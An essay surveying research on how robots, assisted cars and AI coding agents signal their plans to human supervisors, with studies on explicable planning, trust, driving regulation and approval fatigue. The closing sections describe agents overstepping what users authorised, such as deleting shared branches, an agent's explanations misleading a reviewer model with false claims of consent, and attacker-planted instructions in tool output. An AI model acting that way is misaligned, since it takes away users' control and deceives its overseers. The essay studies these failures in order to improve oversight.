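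Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup to the sink, and its supervisor knows this. The arm swings wide because its sensors have detected a thin wire that she can't see. The detour is correct, but she doesn't expect it from an arm heading for the sink, so a fault seems more likely to her. Exaggerating the movement towards the sink would not help, because she already knows where the cup is going. The robot could follow an explicable plan, which stays closer to the path she expects, but here that path runs into the wire. The robot therefore has to tell her about the wire, in words or on a display, and she still has to decide whether to believe it.

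## Robots that plan for what a supervisor expects

A commander supervising a search robot may find its correct route suspicious. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to take a photograph inside a damaged building. The commander is outside with a map from before the disaster, which shows the quickest route as a corridor that rubble now blocks. Collapsed walls have opened another route, which only the robot has mapped.

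The robot can follow an explicable plan, which stays close to the route its supervisor expects. Or it can correct enough of her map that its best route looks best to her too, and then take that route. Researchers call this *model reconciliation*. The "model" can also include her beliefs about what the robot can do. For example, she may not know that a software update lets it carry several samples at once.

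Explicable planning alone is not enough here, because the robot can't take the expected corridor and earlier methods gave it no way to tell the commander why.

### Trading the route against the explanation

The method that Chakraborti and colleagues propose, called MEGA, chooses the route and the explanation together. It searches over maps instead of routes. The software starts from the commander's map and makes one correction at a time, trying the corrections in different combinations. For each partly corrected map, it finds the route she would then think best and works out what that route would really cost. It stops when it reaches a map on which her best route is also the robot's best. From the maps it has examined, it picks the one that minimises

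$$|\mathcal{E}| + \alpha \times \big(C(\pi) - C^*\big)$$

Here $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of facts explained, $C(\pi)$ is the real cost of the route, and $C^*$ is the cost of the robot's best route. The designer sets $\alpha$, the maximum number of facts the robot should explain to save one unit of cost.

Suppose the old corridor would have taken 8 minutes, going through the openings takes 10, and clearing rubble from a different corridor takes 16. These times are invented, but the facts to explain come from the paper's example.

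| What the robot explains | Route the commander then thinks best | Real time | Facts explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The old corridor | Impossible | 0 |
| The old corridor is blocked | Clearing the rubble | 16 minutes | 1 |
| There are two new openings | The old corridor | Impossible | 2 |
| All three facts | Through the openings | 10 minutes | 3 |

Telling the commander only about the openings would show her that the robot's route exists, but the old corridor would still look two minutes quicker. The robot's realistic choices are to clear the rubble, which scores $1 + 6\alpha$, or to go through the openings, which scores 3. The openings have the lower, better score when $\alpha$ is above 1/3, meaning that explaining a fact counts as less than three minutes. If the radio link is poor, or the commander is busy directing a whole operation, the robot may do better to clear the rubble.

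The search can be slow. It took between 1 and 45 seconds on test problems where the two models differed in two facts, and between 53 seconds and an hour and a half where they differed in ten. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) later combined the two remedies in a form that suits ordinary planning software and needs less computation.

Chakraborti and colleagues also had 27 people play the commander. Each person saw 12 maps, each showing a route, and judged whether the route was the best. They could ask for an explanation before answering. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each explanation. The table shows the robot's average costs.

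| Plan | Facts explained | Cost of the route |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| A compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| The plan the person expected | None | 16 |

People asked for explanations of the compromises about as often as they did for the robot's best plans, since neither looked best on their maps. So moving part of the way towards what people expected shortened the explanation without making the plan less suspicious. Going by these averages, a compromise minimizes travel and explanation combined only if explaining a fact counts as much as 2 to 7.5 units of travel. People asked much less often about the plans they expected, but still about a third of the time.

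The evidence is limited because only 25 of the cases were compromises, and the participants could question a route but not stop the robot. The researchers told them they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, but none of the routes was impossible. The study therefore measured whether participants questioned sound plans, but not whether they would approve bad ones. This matters because MEGA always changes the commander's map to match the robot's. If the robot had mistaken a shadow for an opening, MEGA would add the opening to her map, and a route into a wall would look best to her too.

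### Building trust first

Detours and explanations are inefficient if the robot needs them for every task. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023) start from the observation that a supervisor who trusts a robot watches it less. Their robot chooses expected but less efficient plans while trust is low, and its most efficient plans once trust is high.

The model divides the supervisor's trust into levels, and she is less likely to watch the robot at higher levels. An expected plan raises her trust by one level. A surprising plan also raises it if she isn't watching, because she sees only that the robot reached its goal. If she is watching, she stops the robot partway through, and her trust may fall. The robot's cost is then that of the actions it has already taken, plus a penalty for not finishing. The robot chooses plans that minimise its total cost over all future tasks,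 with later costs counting for less.

For example, suppose the expected plan costs 12, the best plan costs 6, and a stop costs 20 in all. If the supervisor watches with probability $\omega$, the best plan costs on average

$$6(1 - \omega) + 20\,\omega = 6 + 14\,\omega$$

This is less than 12 when she watches less than 43% of the time. In the study described below, people watched an estimated 72% of the time at the lowest of four trust levels, and 64%, 52% and 23% at the next three. A robot that considered only the current task would therefore switch to its best plan at the highest trust level. The full model also counts the effect on later tasks, and with most settings it switched one level earlier.

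Zahedi and colleagues tested the trust-aware policy with 79 people, mostly students, who each supervised a robot for ten rounds. The participants' maps differed from the robot's. In each round they either watched the robot, and could stop it, or labelled images for an extra 100 points. They earned 100 points if the robot succeeded and 50 if they stopped it, and lost 200 if it failed. One group's robot used the trust-aware policy. The other groups had a robot that always followed the plan the participant expected, always followed its own best plan, or chose between the two at random.

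By the last round, average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with the random one and 0.39 with the one that always followed its best plan. Trust grew fastest with the robot that always did what people expected, though not significantly faster than with the trust-aware one. But the total cost, including the time people spent watching, averaged 3,170 for the robot that did what people expected and 156 for the trust-aware one.

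Most of this twenty-fold difference probably comes from one task. Zahedi and colleagues gave each trust level its own task, and in the one for the most trusting people, the expected plan cost 500 and the best plan cost 19. In the other three tasks, the expected plan cost at most 9 more than the best one. With more ordinary costs, the saving would be much smaller. They also excluded anyone who had watched in three rounds or fewer, which removed the people who relied on the robot most.

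### What a trusting supervisor misses

The supervisor learns to trust the robot by watching it follow expected plans, which is poor evidence about the surprising plans it will follow later. She also stops watching at about the time the robot starts using those surprising plans. At the monitoring rates above, people would miss 28% of errors at the lowest trust level and 77% at the highest, even if they recognised every error they saw.

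Zahedi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the robot's model of the task is correct. They suggest that a robot less certain of its model should include a large penalty for failing while nobody is watching, so that it doesn't build more trust than it deserves. The penalty helps only with errors whose probability the robot can estimate, and a robot that has mistaken a shadow for an opening may not detect any chance of error.

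Experience with cars suggests the worry is realistic. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, a driving system failed after a series of reliable drives. Of the 22 drivers, 19 intervened only after passing a speed limit sign too fast, and two hit an obstacle. These figures don't show how much of the delay came from the earlier drives. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* notes that people's trust in automation may not predict how well they detect its failures. This is some reassurance about people who are watching the automation, but not about a commander who has turned to other work.

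A supervisor could instead decide how often to watch without relying on trust. Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati (2019), in *To Monitor Or Not*, consider an office robot that has to deliver a coffee and a parcel. It can safely make two trips, at a cost of 17.80, or risk spilling the coffee on the parcel by putting both on one tray. The single trip costs 13.54 if nobody is watching and 26.54 if the supervisor watches and stops it. If she watches a fraction $m$ of the time, the safe plan is cheaper for the robot when

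$$13.54 + 13\,m > 17.80$$

so she needs to watch about a third of the time. The researchers gave 32 graduate students the payoffs in this situation. On the first try, 18 of them watched more than they needed to, 9 watched too little and 5 were close to the best amount. Over five tries, most moved closer to it.

This strategy protects against a robot that chooses a risky plan to save effort when it expects not to be caught. But a robot with a wrong map would take the same bad route whether or not anyone was watching, and a supervisor who watched a third of the time would miss two-thirds of such errors.

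Asking for help may be a safer way to build trust, because it keeps the supervisor involved in difficult tasks. *When To Seek Help* (2024) studied a robot that could either collect an object alone or ask its supervisor for help. The estimates suggest that asking for help with complex tasks can increase trust, and a policy that accounted for trust performed better than one that ignored it.

### Choosing which actions to announce

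A robot that explained every action would soon annoy people, so it needs a rule for choosing which actions to explain. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) proposes one for robots whose software separately records beliefs about the world, goals, and the plans adopted to reach them. In the paper's example, a user asks a robot to put the cups from a table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table but goes to the dishwasher first, because it can't open the door while holding cups.

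For each action, the software keeps a list of the actions the user would expect next. An action can be on the list for any of these reasons:

- It follows directly from the user's order.
- The two actions commonly go together, like opening a door and walking through it.
- The user has seen the robot do one after the other before.

When the robot adopts a plan, the software checks each pair of consecutive actions. If the second action isn't on the first action's list, the software marks it for explanation and adds it to that list, so the robot explains each pairing only once.

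To decide what to say, the software collects the conditions that led to the current plan and to any larger plans it belongs to. It then adds the upcoming actions, up to and including the first one that changes any of those conditions. In the example, the robot would say that the dishwasher is closed and that it is going to open it.

Wang and colleagues based these rules on a survey in which 33 people read about a kitchen robot doing unexpected things. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale roughly tripled the odds that someone wanted an explanation. Even people who weren't surprised wanted one about 42% of the time, according to the fitted model. Explanations that gave the key facts behind an action scored 4.4 on a five-point usefulness scale, compared with 3.9 for listing all the robot's current beliefs and 1.6 for stating only its overall goal. The participants usually knew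 the goal already, as the commander does. Wang and colleagues built a working prototype but have not tested the algorithms with users.

Explaining each pairing only once could keep important information from the commander in the damaged building. Suppose the robot explains that it is leaving the stairwell by a side door because of rubble. The next day it uses the same door because it has detected gas. The pairing is now on the list, so the robot doesn't announce the new reason, although it matters more to the commander.

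*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives another reason to keep explanations short. A *contrastive* explanation says why an agent did one thing instead of another, and leaves out reasons that apply to both. For example, a full explanation of why an agent fetched its staff card to get coffee from a kitchen gives six reasons, but an explanation of why it didn't borrow a colleague's card instead gives only two. In responses from 104 people who read about a pancake robot and a rescue drone, trust was about half a point higher on a five-point scale with contrastive explanations than with full ones. Full explanations were no better than none, and in two of the six scenarios they made people less confident that the system had acted correctly. Longer accounts had a similar effect on most of Chen and colleagues' reviewing models. But Winikoff's systems were always right, so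 the study can't show which kind of explanation would best expose a mistake.

If the supervisor doesn't know the robot's goal, the robot can reveal it by announcing a few well-chosen steps of its plan. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (Persiani and Hellström, 2022) proposes choosing the steps that would most increase the probability she gives to the robot's real plan. Suppose she thinks the robot is equally likely to photograph any of three rooms, all reached by the same corridor. Announcing that it will enter the corridor wouldn't help her tell which room it will photograph, but announcing that it will take a picture in the second room would.

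In a test of this method, 10 people guessed a warehouse robot's goal from descriptions of its plan, which had about nine steps on average. After hearing roughly two steps chosen by the method, people were right 85% of the time. They needed about half the plan to do as well when they heard it in reverse order, and almost all of it when they heard it from the beginning.

This method would help the commander less because she already knows the goal. Her map also rules out the route through the openings, so she gives that route a probability of zero. Under Bayes' rule, the probability stays at zero no matter how many of the route's steps the robot announces, so the robot has to correct her map first.

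*The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2022) places this method in a general framework. The framework assumes that the observer's model of the robot has the same structure as the robot's own, but with different probabilities. Software can then use one measure of the distance between the two models to choose both movements and messages. In a simulated game of walking through tunnels, moving in ways that made its goal clearer reduced the agent's success rate from 99% to 87% at the strongest setting. The new part of the framework explains the agent's choices by highlighting areas of its view. The paper gives a few examples of these explanations but no user data on them.

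### When the robot is wrong about the supervisor

All these methods need a correct model of what the supervisor expects. MEGA assumes that the robot knows exactly what is on her map and that she can work out the best route on it. If the robot wrongly assumes that she has the new map, it will go through the openings without explanation, and she may stop it. If it wrongly assumes that she has the old one, it may unnecessarily take 16 minutes for a 10-minute journey. Contrastive explanations also depend on guessing which alternative she had in mind. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, the explanation covered why the robot didn't flip a pancake by throwing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip.

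Where a factory or a household has clear procedures, designers can use them to build the model of what a supervisor expects, as *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) suggests. For other tasks, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) says that people's models are hard to acquire and the robot has to learn them. A supervisor can also revise her expectations as she watches the robot act, and *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) tries to account for these changes.

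In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) consider it unrealistic to assume that the robot knows the user's mental model. Their wheelchair-mounted arm waits for the user to ask a question, such as why it can't grasp a greenish cup. A language model compares the question with the robot's records and explains the difference, for example that the robot hasn't located the cup. The user can then correct the robot. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) also argues that the human and robot should correct each other, since neither is likely to start with a complete model.

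In tests on recorded scenes, Besch and colleagues' method explained every missing object correctly. It explained other unmet conditions correctly 79% of the time, and 92% after the researchers added a dictionary of unusual names, such as the IKEA product name the robot had stored for a kitchen cabinet. They have not yet done a user study. The method also runs only when the user asks a question, and by then a supervisor might already have stopped the robot.

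The robot can also give an explanation that works for several models the supervisor might have, as *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes. If the commander might have either the old map or one that already shows the blocked corridor, the robot can explain all three facts so that the explanation works in both cases. The more maps she might have, the longer the explanation becomes.

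*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) deals with reports for the next worker on a task. That worker may not have been chosen when the report is due, so the reports describe the state of the task without modeling the reader. For a new commander coming on shift, such a report might list every changed passage in the building, which is the information overload that MEGA was meant to prevent.

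## Cars that say what they will do before they do it

A car on a motorway covers about 30 metres every second, so its messages to the driver have to be short, whereas a search robot can usually wait while its commander reads about a blocked corridor. Researchers have used driving simulators to test what these messages should contain and when the driver should receive them.

### What to say, and when

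In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) had 64 university students drive a 12-kilometre simulated course. The students drove the car themselves, but it braked automatically for obstacles such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before the car braked, one group heard a voice say "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing.

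Drivers who heard the reason rated the car higher on a scale that included how helpful and reliable it was. Drivers felt best when they heard only the reason. Those who heard both parts of the message felt worst but drove most safely, running over the edge of the road 1.1 times on average, compared with 2.8 times for those who heard only "Car is braking". Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made people feel that the car was in charge, and that they then paid less attention to the steering, which was still their job.

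This explanation is plausible, but the result is fairly weak. The researchers compared six measures of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs, and only the road-edge measure differed significantly. If the six were independent, a difference that large would appear by chance in at least one of them about 6% of the time. The full message also takes more than two seconds to say at a normal pace, so the car would have started braking before it finished giving the reason. That may be part of why people disliked the message.

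The second experiment varied when the car explained itself. In *Look who's talking now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues put 32 people in a simulated car that did all the driving. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, and on each drive the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as pulling over for a police car. On one drive it gave no explanation. On another it explained itself seven seconds before acting, for example "Emergency vehicle approaching. Stopping." On a third it explained itself within a second after acting. On the remaining drive it gave its explanation, asked for spoken approval seven seconds later, and didn't act if the person said no.

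People gave the car the highest trust ratings when it explained its actions before taking them. They also preferred this car to the ones that gave no explanation or asked permission. Explaining afterwards was no better than giving no explanation. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the four drives.

Being able to refuse did little to improve people's ratings, and they thought the car that asked permission was less intelligent than the one that only explained its plan beforehand. But when they ranked the four drives by trust, they placed those two about equal and above the others. The events also differed between drives. For instance, only the car that asked permission proposed changing its route because of unclear lane markings, which could have made it seem less capable regardless of how it communicated.

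*The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compared three styles of explanation. In the experiment, 270 people watched online videos of a car following another vehicle, changing lanes or braking in an emergency. Each person saw one of these situations in three versions. The car gave only its status or decision in one, added a neutral reason in another, and gave the same reason in soothing, empathetic language in the third.

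On a five-point scale, the neutral reason lowered perceived risk by 0.25 points and the soothing one by 0.34, but the difference between them was not significant. The soothing reason made people feel better than the neutral one did, by 0.18 points. Neither changed how willing people were to use such a car. People were more satisfied with explanations of emergency braking and lane changes than with explanations of following. That comparison is less certain because the analysis treated each person's three ratings as if they came from three different people.

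### Trust is the wrong thing to count

None of these experiments shows whether drivers stopped fewer correct manoeuvres or more wrong ones. Koo and colleagues did not report whether anyone tried to override the braking. Du and colleagues told participants they could not take control, and did not report how often anyone refused permission. Jin and colleagues' participants watched videos.

The cars' actions were also reasonable throughout, so the participants had good grounds for trusting them. Suppose a car announces "Slow lorry ahead, changing lanes" but has missed a motorcycle beside it. The manoeuvre is dangerous even though the stated reason is true. A driver who has learned to trust these messages may check her mirror less carefully, and researchers using a trust questionnaire would count that as a success. Soothing language is especially worrying because it doesn't help her tell a safe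 lane change from an unsafe one.

A better experiment would include some mistaken manoeuvres, let drivers cancel any manoeuvre, and count both the correct ones they cancelled and the mistaken ones they allowed. It would also need many correct manoeuvres for each mistaken one. Otherwise drivers would soon expect mistakes, and the results would apply poorly to an ordinary commute.

### A legal duty to give notice

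Carmakers already must follow rules on announcements. UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible and must keep watching. The original version, the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), states that drivers are likely to supervise such a system less closely the better it is. *UN R171* (2024), a proposal from UNECE, the UN commission that develops the regulation, became the first series of amendments and added rules for systems that start manoeuvres themselves.

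The amended text, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), allows a car to start its own manoeuvres only on motorways, and only while it still requires the driver to keep her hands on the wheel. She must also be attentive. After warning her to look at the road, the car must wait at least seven seconds before starting a manoeuvre.

The duty to give notice has several parts:

- The car has to show the driver the planned manoeuvre visually, and its indicator lights don't count.
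- It has to aim to do this early enough for her to understand both the manoeuvre and the traffic around her, allowing for how complicated they are.
- It has to announce the start of a lane change in a second way, such as by sound, unless it has determined that she saw the visual message.
- She must have enough time to reject the manoeuvre easily, or to take back control.

If she rejects a manoeuvre, the car may not start the same one again unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent.

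The regulation doesn't specify how many seconds' notice the driver must get, and leaves the manufacturer to justify its timing to the approval authority. The three seconds it mentions is the usual minimum notice to other road users before a lane change. That period ends when the front tyre crosses the lane marking, so the car may already be moving sideways before then. A fixed minimum for the driver would be easier to test, but three seconds could be plenty on an empty road and too little in heavy traffic.

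The driver can also intervene once the manoeuvre has begun. If she steers against it, the car must abandon it, but small corrections or steering that supports the manoeuvre don't have to end it. Overcoming the car's steering must take no more than 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to lift five kilograms. These rules are much safer than the arrangement at Nagoya, where the autopilot stayed on and kept trimming against the pilot's push.

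A car may make only manoeuvres that have a justifiable reason, such as following its route. The manufacturer explains those reasons in its documentation for the authority, but the rules on notice don't expressly require the car to tell the driver why it is changing lanes. "Changing lanes" on its own gives the action without the reason, as does "Car is braking", the message associated with the worst lane-keeping in Koo and colleagues' experiment. Several seconds' notice usually leaves time to add a reason, such as "slow lorry ahead".

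The regulation could eventually provide some of the missing evidence on overrides. Manufacturers have to report at least once a year on how their systems perform, including how many system-initiated manoeuvres were aborted. But the required figure doesn't separate the manoeuvres that drivers stopped from those the car aborted itself. Even if it did, someone would still have to work out which interventions by drivers were necessary, perhaps by simulating what would have happened without them.

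Regulators are already considering a further expansion. In January 2026 a UN working party adopted a draft second series of amendments and sent it for a vote in June, according to UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), says the draft would let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking, on any type of road if the driver's hands are on the wheel and on motorways even if they are off it. ETSC objects that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. For the same reason, a camera that tracks a driver's eyes can't show whether she has understood an announcement.

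At the same meeting, China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before extending them. The task force's chair replied that each new series added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. The chair of the working party said it would welcome safety data from all delegations. It is odd to add uses before collecting safety data, though regulators can't collect much data on system-initiated manoeuvres until they permit some.

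### When there is no time for a message

A lane change to pass a slow lorry can usually wait several seconds. If the driver wrongly rejects it, the car stays behind the lorry and arrives slightly later, but if she wrongly allows it, it could cause a crash, so it makes sense to give her time to refuse.

Emergency braking is different. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. If the car waits $t$ seconds and then brakes at 8 m/s², it needs a distance in metres of

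$$13.9\,t + \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 13.9\,t + 12$$

If the car brakes at once, it stops in 12 metres. If it first spends one second on a message, it reaches the pedestrian at about 14 km/h. If it spends two seconds, it hits the pedestrian at full speed before it starts to brake. The car can still speak while braking, but the driver can't use that message to decide whether it should start braking.

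The regulation similarly requires the car to announce manoeuvres but not straight-line braking, because it defines a manoeuvre as a change of path that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. Even for a manoeuvre, the car may shorten the notice if a collision is imminent, but it must still inform the driver as early as it can.

The car can instead announce a policy. Before setting off, the driver learns that the car will brake hard for anything in its path and won't warn her first. F-16 pilots are in much the same position with Auto-GCAS, which acts too late for a useful discussion but follows a rule they know. Similarly, Koo and colleagues suggest that a driver who already knows the car brakes for obstacles can infer from the short message "Obstacle ahead" that it is about to brake.

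The text in the Official Journal of the European Union requires two such announcements from a car that can start its own manoeuvres. The car has to show whether it might start one by itself in its current mode, or only after the driver has asked or agreed. While stationary, it also has to ask her to confirm that she has read and understood the instructions, normally at least once a month, though it can skip the request if it knows that she has already answered. The display is probably more useful because it shows the car's current state. People often click through instructions without reading them, and the Tupolev's crew had passed a course on TCAS before the Überlingen collision, but the training did not prevent it.

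Explaining the car's policy in advance takes no time at the critical moment, but it doesn't help the driver judge whether the car is right on this occasion. If she knows that her car brakes without warning, she may assume that it has detected a hazard, even when it has braked for a shadow. That makes her less likely to press the accelerator during a correct stop, but also less likely to recognise a fault. A short message afterwards, such as "Braked for pedestrian on the left", would let her compare the car's reason with what she saw. Explanations after the event didn't raise trust in Du and colleagues' experiment, but they could still be worth giving if they help drivers notice and report mistakes.

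### Pedestrians who know that the car will stop

Pedestrians, like the driver, can learn a car's policy. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball treats a crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both lose badly if neither does. He argues that pedestrians will be able to step out in front of self-driving cars with impunity because the cars will avoid risk.

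A simple version of the argument, with notation that isn't his, shows how much depends on the driver's unreliability. Let $g$ be what a pedestrian gains by crossing now instead of waiting, $L$ what she loses if the car hits her, and $p$ the probability that it fails to stop. She does better to step out when

$$(1 - p)\,g > p\,L$$

If being hit is a million times as bad as waiting, she should cross only when $p$ is below about one in a million. A human driver might be drunk, distracted or stubborn, so she waits. A car that always stops when it physically can has a $p$ close to zero, as long as she leaves it enough room.

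Millard-Ball concludes that city streets could become much friendlier to pedestrians, which many residents would welcome, but that self-driving cars would be slow in busy areas, which could put people off using them.

Events in San Francisco have since shown that people will exploit this caution. In 2023 activists immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. In 2024 two men stood in front of a Waymo taxi and asked the woman inside for her phone number. Stopping for people in the road is the right policy in almost every situation, but here it left her stuck with men who were harassing her. Because these were deliberate stunts or harassment, they don't show how often ordinary pedestrians cut in front of driverless cars to save a few seconds, as Millard-Ball's argument predicts they will.

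Keeping the policy secret would not help much, because anyone can discover it by stepping off the kerb. The regulation also calls for manoeuvres to be predictable for other road users, for good reason. The indicator warns a driver in the next lane, but it also gives her three seconds to speed up and close the gap. If she does, the car has to wait or give up the lane change.

The car also can't bluff for long. The dot in Dragan and colleagues' experiment kept people guessing by mixing honest and deceptive movements, but a car can't occasionally hit someone to make its threats believable. Fences and fines might deter some people from stepping out. A car could also brake later and harder to make stepping out feel less safe, but this would leave less room for error on a wet road.

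If pedestrians keep stepping out, the person supervising the car may lose patience and press the accelerator, overriding a car that was right to wait. If the car brakes later to discourage them, she may think it hasn't detected them and brake herself. A dashboard symbol showing that the car has detected a pedestrian could reassure her without being visible to people on the pavement.

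## Coding and web agents: approving plans and approving single commands

An *AI agent* is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Coding agents write and run software, and web agents look things up and fill in forms. Someone supervising a coding agent can usually take longer over each request for approval than the few seconds a driver has to consider a lane change her car has announced, but the supervisor may get so many requests that she stops reading them.

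### Plans, permission prompts and progress messages

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work within her project. Some exist only on her computer, and others are on a server she shares with colleagues. The agent could show her a *plan* before it starts, such as deleting all branches, local and shared, that nobody has changed for three months. Or it could start work and show her a *permission prompt* before a single command, such as the one that deletes the old branches on the server. In both cases it waits for her answer.

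The plan shows her the overall approach before the agent has changed anything, but not how each step will turn out. The prompt shows the exact command, but she has to work out how it fits into the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case, in which the company's own coding agent went straight to deleting branches on the server, although the user may have meant only local ones.

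Many agents also write short progress messages, which OpenAI calls *preambles*, before they use a tool. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to outline a plan at the start of a long task and then give brief updates, according to The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends one or two sentences that acknowledge the request and state the first step, because this can make an application seem more responsive. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about these tools, found that this makes it feel less like the model has crashed during a long task.

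A preamble usefully reassures a supervisor that the agent is still working. But the agent doesn't wait for her answer, so the preamble helps her catch a mistake only if she is reading at the time and can interrupt quickly enough. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns developers that progress messages collapse once the final answer appears, so the answer has to make sense without them. If the agent mentions only in a preamble that it is counting the server's branches as old, the developer may never find out.

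### Approval fatigue

People who have clicked "approve" many times tend to stop paying attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, reported that by August 2026 users accepted 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans.

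This suggests that people think harder about plans, but it doesn't prove it. Most commands are routine, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. A developer might also reject a sound plan because it surprised her, which would be a false alarm, or because reading it gave her a better idea.

Anthropic also ran an experiment on permission prompts with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, the main part of what Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

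Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these results while announcing that the automated check would become the default on most of its plans. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. But real users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the automated check. The decline over a session is also what we would expect from approval fatigue.

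A more serious gap is that Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for this experiment. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. A 97% approval rate also doesn't show that users raise few false alarms. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a user rejects 3% of all commands and 13.6% of the dangerous ones. That user rejects 30 of every 1,000 commands, and only about one rejection in 220 stops a dangerous command. Many of the other rejections may be meant to redirect the agent, but some would be false alarms.

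### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Users who tire of approval prompts can switch them off. By June 2026, about half of command-line Claude Code users had written rules that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed altogether.

Experienced users are more likely to let an agent approve everything automatically, and they also interrupt it more often. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites data Anthropic published in February 2026, in which people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reposted by The Greek Courier, reports that new users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%.

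Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the change, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than nine in ten turns still ran without interruption. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, and longer turns leave more time to interrupt. The figures don't show how many interruptions were necessary, and some users may have interrupted to add information rather than to object.

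### A reviewer that ignores explanations

Anthropic's automated check uses a second language model as the supervisor. This model receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed commands. The software removes all the agent's explanations because they could mislead the reviewer into approving a bad command, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also removes the output of the agent's tools, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker.

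When Anthropic left in the agent's messages and the tool output, the check did worse on a set of real actions that had gone beyond what users authorised. When Anthropic also removed the user's request, leaving only the commands, the check missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for. So the check worked best when it had the user's own words and the exact action, without the agent's reasons. The evidence is limited because the set contained only 52 actions and the comparison didn't separate the effect of the agent's explanations from that of the tool output. Detailed explanations made most of Chen and colleagues' reviewing models too suspicious of correct recommendations, so an explanation can apparently make a model either too trusting or too suspicious.

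Anthropic did report false alarms for this earlier version of the check. In a sample of 10,000 real commands from the company's staff, a quick first pass blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower second pass reconsidered only the blocked commands and reduced that figure to 0.4%, but the full system missed 17% of the 52 overreaching actions. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to proceed, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

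In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Because users know what they meant, they may help most by answering questions about their intentions, such as whether "old branches" includes the ones on the server.

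Showing her every command that the check allows would probably not achieve this. In the experiment with paid testers, the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through. But they weren't working on their own projects, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well people notice that an agent has misunderstood what they want.

### Work that looks reasonable

People also review an agent's work after it has finished, usually from a record of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, run at Microsoft Research with a web agent called Magentic-UI. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

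In the first study, people used the agent for several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed the estimate, and none of them arrived at the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price, and only two people noticed.

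The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written justification with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the justification and 65% with the list. They accepted 92%, 83% and 100% of correct answers, respectively. The displays were used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

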